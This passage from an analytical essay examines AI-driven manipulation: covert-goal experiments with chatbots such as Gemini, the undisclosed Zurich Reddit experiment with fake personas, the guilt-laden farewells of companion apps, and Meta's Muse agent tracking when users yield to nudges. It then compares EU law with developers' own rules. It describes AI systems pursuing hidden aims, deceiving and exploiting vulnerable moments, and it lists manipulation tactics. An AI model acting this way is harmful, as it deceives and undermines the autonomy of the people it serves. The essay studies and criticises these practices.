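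Persuasion by evidence can also be dishonest. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to emphasise facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. A listener who weighs these claims carefully is still reasoning from bad information, and can't easily check 25 of them in one conversation.

### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied an AI assistant's aim. Their 233 participants considered imaginary situations involving either money or emotional difficulties, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral assistant tried to help. A second secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

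In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had only the hidden aim, 41.5% when it also had the tactics, and 12.8% when it was neutral. In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%, one in the abstract and the other in the results section. The gap is large either way, but it doesn't show how people would have chosen without an assistant.

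The tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. People also rarely thought badly of the assistant that was working against them. In the emotional situations, 86.4% found the assistant that had a hidden aim but not the tactics helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral assistant.

Giving an AI system the aim of persuading people has little effect if the system does little to pursue it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored product 26.8% of the time when a shopping chatbot merely listed sponsored products first, compared with 22.4% when they used an ordinary search page. That difference could easily be due to chance.

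The 10,101 participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* faced a wider range of choices, about public policy, investments and health supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of swaying them towards one side, and the rest read cards that favoured one side. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another they gave it the goal without telling it to use those tactics and told it not to deceive people.

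The study defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately getting around or weakening their capacity to reason. To measure it in the policy conversations, a second language model checked every reply for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making the person doubt their surroundings
- making the person doubt their own perception
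- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini used at least one of these in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and 8.8% when given only the goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how they changed people's policy views or their willingness to sign a petition or donate. But the version explicitly told to manipulate strengthened existing views about investments in more people, and reversed preferences about supplements in more people, than the version given only the goal.

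People changed their minds less when Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it maligned others or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mostly when people were already resisting.

The list of tactics would cover the false deadline in message C, but not James giving his cousin Jacques only good arguments, or an adviser telling Dana only the true facts that favoured staying. Gemini may have manipulated people by Susser and colleagues' standard even when it used none of the eight tactics, because its goal was covert. The 8.8% is best read as a measure of how often Gemini used some crude methods.

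The change in people's views also cannot serve as a measure of manipulation. The study calls that outcome "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have produced some of it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) examined 1,035 conversations in which people sought everyday advice, some of it from AI systems with hidden incentives, and found no correlation between the manipulative strategies and how far people's beliefs moved.

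That study also tested how well leading language models could predict the change in a person's belief. Their forecasts correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it. Forecasting from a transcript is a different task from choosing what to say next, so these figures don't directly measure how well a persuading model predicts its effect. But together with Sabour and colleagues' results, they make it hard to believe that an AI system must predict individuals accurately before it can manipulate them.

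### Telling people what the system is doing

Matz and colleagues tested whether people would resist a message if they knew it was personalised. They repeated their test of iPhone advertisements with 471 people and told some of them that an AI had written the advertisements to appeal to different personalities. Telling them this made no detectable difference to how strongly they preferred the advertisements that suited them. Each group had only about 157 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The participants also didn't learn which advertisement was meant for someone like them.

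Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed the personalisation without being told about it. Those who received context-based personalisation rated the advice as much more tailored to them (5.57 out of 7, against 3.39) and felt more influenced by it, but they still changed their rankings more often. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to guard against influence, since people who think an adviser has considered their circumstances have some reason to listen, and these participants didn't know that the adviser had settled on its ranking beforehand.

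*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a much fuller disclosure. Its 488 participants sought advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden objective. During the conversation, some of them saw labels for the system's manipulative tactics, highlights on the words concerned and an explanation of the hidden incentive behind the tactics. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the system's objective than the other participants' beliefs did.

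In interviews about an early version, people liked short labels beside the messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel that listed everything at once. One participant had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" without knowing how, and said the labels helped for that reason.

People who are told that advice is personalised, as by the label "Chosen for you" on Dana's message, still don't know whether it serves their interests. Smith and colleagues' participants learned the system's goal and its strategy for achieving it. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the system lost most of its influence once people knew its strategy, so that influence had depended largely on secrecy.

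The interface revealed tactics and incentives together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Because every participant talked to a manipulative system, the experiment also doesn't show whether similar warnings would make people distrust an honest one, which matters for any law that relies on disclosure.

### What an average can hide

An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that personal information made AI slightly more persuasive to everyone, or that it moved one person in 50 by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest. When each participant sees only one version, researchers can't use the average alone to distinguish these possibilities, because they don't know how the same person would have responded to the other version.

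Some experiments have found differences between groups. Hackenburg and Margetts found that personalised messages persuaded people aged 46 or over significantly more than younger people. Sabour and colleagues found that, in financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option. In Rahman and colleagues' study, less experienced investors felt more influenced by GPT-5.4, but there was no reliable sign that personal context affected them more than it affected experts. Such comparisons can miss people who are vulnerable for reasons other than age or experience, such as Dana on a night after a long shift.

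The small average effects count against the idea that personal data gives AI general power over political opinion, but they are weaker evidence that nobody is strongly influenced. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to treat just 2% of users differently. A company that can see who responds doesn't need a large average effect. If one person in 50 is persuaded, it can keep writing to that person and leave the other 49 alone.

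## AI systems that learn each user's responses, and the rules for them

Millions of people now use AI assistants that keep notes on them. Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, can read its users' email, do their grocery shopping and cancel their subscriptions. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), one of Muse's internal prompts contains the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Such a note is a very small response model, because it predicts how one person will react to one kind of message at one time of day.

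### How an assistant comes to know its user

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, mostly added when a user told it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the method that has since replaced it. A background process goes through a user's past conversations and writes its own account of her, including things she mentioned in passing. It also updates the account over time, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it.

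OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful facts into later conversations, respects users' preferences and stays up to date. In one example, ChatGPT remembers which underwater camera a user owns and recommends a compatible flash trigger. The memory could meet all these criteria without predicting what would change a user's mind, but years of conversations contain plenty of information that could be used to predict it.

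People also reveal a lot to an assistant without stating it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* lists engagement, the edits people make and the flow of conversation as feedback a model could keep learning from. These signals need careful interpretation. If Dana shortens a reply before using it, she probably likes short replies, but if she is still chatting at one in the morning, we know only that something kept her there. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, criticizes designers for calling such habits "preferences". For example, a recovering alcoholic may look at pictures of drinks without wanting anyone to offer him one.

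Personal agents learn the most about users, because users connect their accounts to them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes its Dots as "always-on agents", each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. On 2 December, they became available to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Meta's Muse goes through the day's conversations every night. Every hour, it updates its files on the user and on people who appear in the user's messages, whether or not those people use Muse. TIME found that it also tries to infer goals the user has "not said out loud". Muse had an estimated 11.2 million accounts by late November, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

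These agents can also start a conversation. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo of OpenAI wrote that the real breakthrough would come when assistants help people reach their goals "without waiting for you to prompt them". A forecast of when someone is easiest to persuade is of little use to a chatbot that only answers, because it can't choose when to approach her. An agent that sends messages unasked has to choose a time, and it can choose one that is convenient for her or one when its message is most likely to succeed.

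### What companies do with this knowledge

TIME took its findings from instruction files that Muse's users can open, and Meta did not dispute the findings. They show that Meta designed Muse to learn which nudges work on each user, but not that Muse nudges people against their interests. For example, someone who has asked for help going to bed earlier may welcome a short reminder after 10 p.m.

Muse's agents also pass on general lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive, with names removed. Meta says it uses these lessons to improve the product and that agents don't share them directly with each other. Meta can therefore build a population-level model from what its agents learn about individuals.

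Meta also says that Muse's data does not reach its advertising system (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). If Meta keeps this promise, it removes the most obvious motive for misusing the data, but it still gains when people grow attached to Muse. Muse's instructions are to "strengthen your relationship" with users by picking up their inside jokes and, in voice mode, never to call itself an AI.

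One of Meta's instructions to Muse clearly involves concealment. When a user asks Muse to forget something, Muse must not point out that the message in which she mentioned it may stay in the chat. She may well want to know this, and Meta could expect that without a model of her in particular, since almost anyone making that request would want to know.

Montana's attorney general is leading a multistate investigation into reports that Meta's Muse reads messages without permission, profiles people who don't use it and exposes private details through shared chat links. Meta has 30 days to respond to his demand for records. The reports are about how Muse collects and protects personal information, not how it influences people.

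Advertising gives a company a more direct reason to influence its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns in ChatGPT, which now carries advertisements in 89 countries. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation and helps select the advertisement. When Pogorelec (2026) described the policy in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, the choice of advertisement depended on the current topic, not on past chats or memories.

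OpenAI says that it labels advertisements clearly and that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says it assesses each conversation to help keep advertisements out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). To do that, its software has to recognise when a user is vulnerable, which an unscrupulous advertiser would also want to know. The same announcement mentions a measurement firm's finding that the advertisements significantly increased purchases from Dose, a wellness brand, which is evidence of influence but not of manipulation.

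OpenAI is also testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business has sponsored. The user knows who is paying, unlike the people in Sabour and colleagues' experiments, whose assistants had hidden aims. But she may not know whether the agent would mention a better product from another company.

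In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou worry that assistants that anticipate people will "intercept" their initiative, though companies have not been shown to do this. If Dana's agent renews her language course because it correctly predicts that she would have done so, it has not deceived anyone or exploited a weakness, but Dana never asked herself whether she still wanted to learn the language. This loss of practice in deciding may matter, and it would grow as the predictions improved, but it is not manipulation.

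### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich made the best-known attempt to use inferred personal details to persuade people without their knowledge. They wanted to know how persuasive AI would be outside the laboratory, and chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

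Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions. In one, a language model received only the post it was answering. In another, a second model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leanings from their recent posting history, so that the reply could suit that person. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

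The personalised comments earned deltas about 18% of the time, the generic ones about 17%, and those in the forum's own style 9%. The researchers put the rate for human commenters at about 3%. The AI comments did far better than human ones, but tailoring them to guesses about the post's author added almost nothing. The comparison with people is rough, because human commenters choose which posts to answer and often don't try very hard.

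The researchers told the forum's moderators only after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers had even told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. The moderators also objected to the false identities the AI had used, which included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

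The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that the topic was important, and that the experiment would have been impossible if people had known about it. This design probably did require secrecy, but that alone didn't entitle them to run it. The university's ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, though its advice was not binding.

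Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. The researchers decided not to publish.

A false claim to be a rape survivor misleads readers whether or not the writer knows their age, and the generic comments could contain such claims too. Inferring people's ethnicity and politics from their posts may also be wrong, but it would be a separate wrong, even if every inference had been mistaken. The experiment is strong evidence that people resent hidden influence, but weak evidence that their resentment depends on the influence being based on an accurate model of them.

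### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 responses to users' farewells from six popular apps and found that 37% used at least one of six tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something she would miss, such as a secret or a photograph. Others ignored the goodbye, or described the companion holding on to her so that she couldn't leave.

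De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on American adults who chatted with an experimental companion. After saying goodbye, people who received the most effective farewells sent up to 14 times as many messages as those who received a neutral reply. Some stayed out of curiosity and others because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

An app needs almost no knowledge of a user to do this. It only has to detect that she is saying goodbye and rely on the common expectation that people find it awkward to leave someone who is pleading with them. In the experiments, everyone in a given condition received the same kind of farewell. This is manipulation by most definitions, and it works with a very simple model of how people respond.

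Participants who received the clingier farewells were more likely to call the app manipulative and to say they would stop using it. Hints about something they would miss also kept people chatting, but provoked much less resentment. An app that learned from each user's reactions could therefore find out who tolerates guilt and who needs a subtler approach, though the study didn't test that. It also doesn't show whether any company chose these tactics deliberately or the software picked them up in training. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of them.

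### What people say they object to

The most useful surveys are older than these products. *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents mostly accepted personalised shopping and entertainment, but in all three countries they objected to personalised political campaigning and to the use of sensitive information such as religion or sexual orientation. They were also more willing to accept personalised services than the collection of the data those services need.

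The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 77% of Americans thought it unacceptable for social media companies to use data about people's online activities to show them political advertisements. In an American survey that Joseph Turow and colleagues published in 2012, 86% of respondents did not want political advertisements tailored to their interests, and 61% did not want tailored advertisements for products.

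Political use has consistently bothered people most, while objections to personalisation vary with its purpose. This pattern fits the view that personalisation is not wrong in itself. But the surveys covered advertisements and data, not assistants with hidden aims, so they don't show whether people would mind a hidden aim more than the use of their data. Someone might also object to an honest political message because she doesn't want a party to know her religion.

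### European law

European Union law defines which manipulation by AI is prohibited, and that definition will increasingly affect personal agents. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's launch in the EU in December. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

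Article 5(1)(a) has several conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

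Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no hidden or deceptive technique.

Neither provision mentions prediction. It comes up in the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which are not binding but show how the Commission interprets the Act. One of their examples of a manipulative technique is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or exploits their individual weaknesses. But the guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy, and they count personalised recommendations as persuasion if the system is transparent and users have control. Under the guidelines, a company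 may therefore predict its users' responses as accurately as it can, provided it meets those conditions.

The guidelines can apply to a system that learns to manipulate without anyone intending it. They would apply to the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations if it were a real product and the harm were serious enough.

The main limit on the ban is that it requires significant harm. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and small harms can add up to a significant one. A chatbot whose clingy reply to a goodbye keeps someone talking for ten more minutes is unlikely to meet that threshold unless this happens night after night and makes the person ill.

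*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* criticised a draft of the Act for covering only subliminal techniques, which hardly work. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The paper also proposed that any psychological difference between people should count as a vulnerability if someone measures and exploits it, and that loss of time and loss of autonomy should count as harms. Parliament and the member states did not adopt these ideas. If they had, the law would have come much closer to regulating prediction itself, because a company could have created a legally protected vulnerability just by discovering it, though it would have broken the law only by exploiting it.

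Older consumer law is broader in some ways, because it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bars traders from leaving out important information that the average consumer needs for a decision. It also bars them from exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This second rule applies only if the trader knows about the misfortune, but it does not require an accurate prediction of what the consumer will do.

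The Commission concluded in a 2024 review that consumer law did not deal well enough with some online practices, including advertising that exploits personal problems, money troubles or low moods. It plans to address these practices, along with addictive design and misleading interfaces, in a Digital Fairness Act. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the Act could become law.

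### The developers' own rules

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids Claude to influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't have it manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency, so message C would be ruled out.

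The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts. A later version adds that the assistant must not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal. These rules focus on the assistant's motive, and it is less clear how they apply to a sponsored agent, whose agenda belongs to the business that pays for it. OpenAI's usage policies separately forbid its customers to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

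In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tests for under its Frontier Safety Framework. This category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The framework sets a threshold for a model's abilities, not a rule for how an assistant should treat a user. A model that predicts people very well would be more likely to reach that threshold, but the threshold is defined by the harm the model could be used to cause.

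### One forecast, used in three ways

Suppose the language company runs an assistant that remembers Dana and can predict her reaction to almost anything it might write. The company wants her to buy a year's subscription for £120. It could use the assistant's predictions in three ways.

The assistant could explain more clearly how to switch off the drills. It has learned that Dana skips lists of instructions but follows examples, so it shows her an example. Every rule above allows this, however accurately the assistant predicts her response. It also easily passes Anthropic's disclosure test, because the assistant could tell Dana why it used an example and she would probably thank it.

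The assistant could send Dana a truthful offer at eleven at night after a long shift, because that is when she usually says yes. Anthropic's rule forbids this because the assistant would be exploiting her tiredness. OpenAI's probably does too, if the seller's wish to make a sale counts as an agenda. The AI Act would not stop it, because tiredness is not a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) and £120 is hardly significant harm. If the assistant were selling Dana a £20,000 loan that she could not repay, the harm would be significant, and Article 5(1)(a) could well apply. Article 5(1)(b) might also apply if the assistant had chosen her because she was in debt.

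But choosing a moment is not always exploitation. An assistant could use the same forecast of her moods to wait for her day off because she reads more carefully then, and nobody would have reason to complain.

The assistant could also leave out that the live lessons will end in the spring, because it expects that Dana would refuse if she knew. EU consumer law probably forbids this omission, since the lessons are a main feature of what she is buying, and would do so even if the assistant had no idea how she would react. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly mentions concealing relevant facts, and Anthropic's constitution counts creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. Whether the AI Act prohibits the omission again depends on the harm.

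| Rule | What triggers it | Clearer explanation | Moment of least resistance | Withheld fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive technique, with significant harm | Allowed | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, with significant harm | Allowed | Tiredness alone is not covered | Covered only if it exploits such a vulnerability |
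| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading omission, or exploiting a known misfortune | Allowed | Tiredness is probably not serious enough | Probably banned |
| Anthropic's constitution | Exploiting weakness, bypassing reason or deceiving | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if it creates a false impression |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering for the assistant's own agenda | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden if it serves such an agenda |
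| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability for severe, large-scale harm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The developers' rules are stricter than the AI Act on the late-night offer, but a company can rewrite its own rules, and outsiders have trouble checking whether its models follow them. At a workshop in March 2026, thirty privacy and security specialists considered what should count as a breach by an AI agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) counts manipulation and sycophancy as breaches, and argues that an organisation can't measure compliance until it has said explicitly what its agent may do. It also points out that the logs needed to trace an agent's behaviour can intrude on people's privacy.

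The late-night offer shows why such logs matter. The assistant's message is accurate, and its timing would not seem odd, since plenty of companies send offers in the evening. The only evidence against the company would be a line in the assistant's notes about when Dana gives in. Muse's users can open the files where their agent keeps such notes, if they know the files exist.
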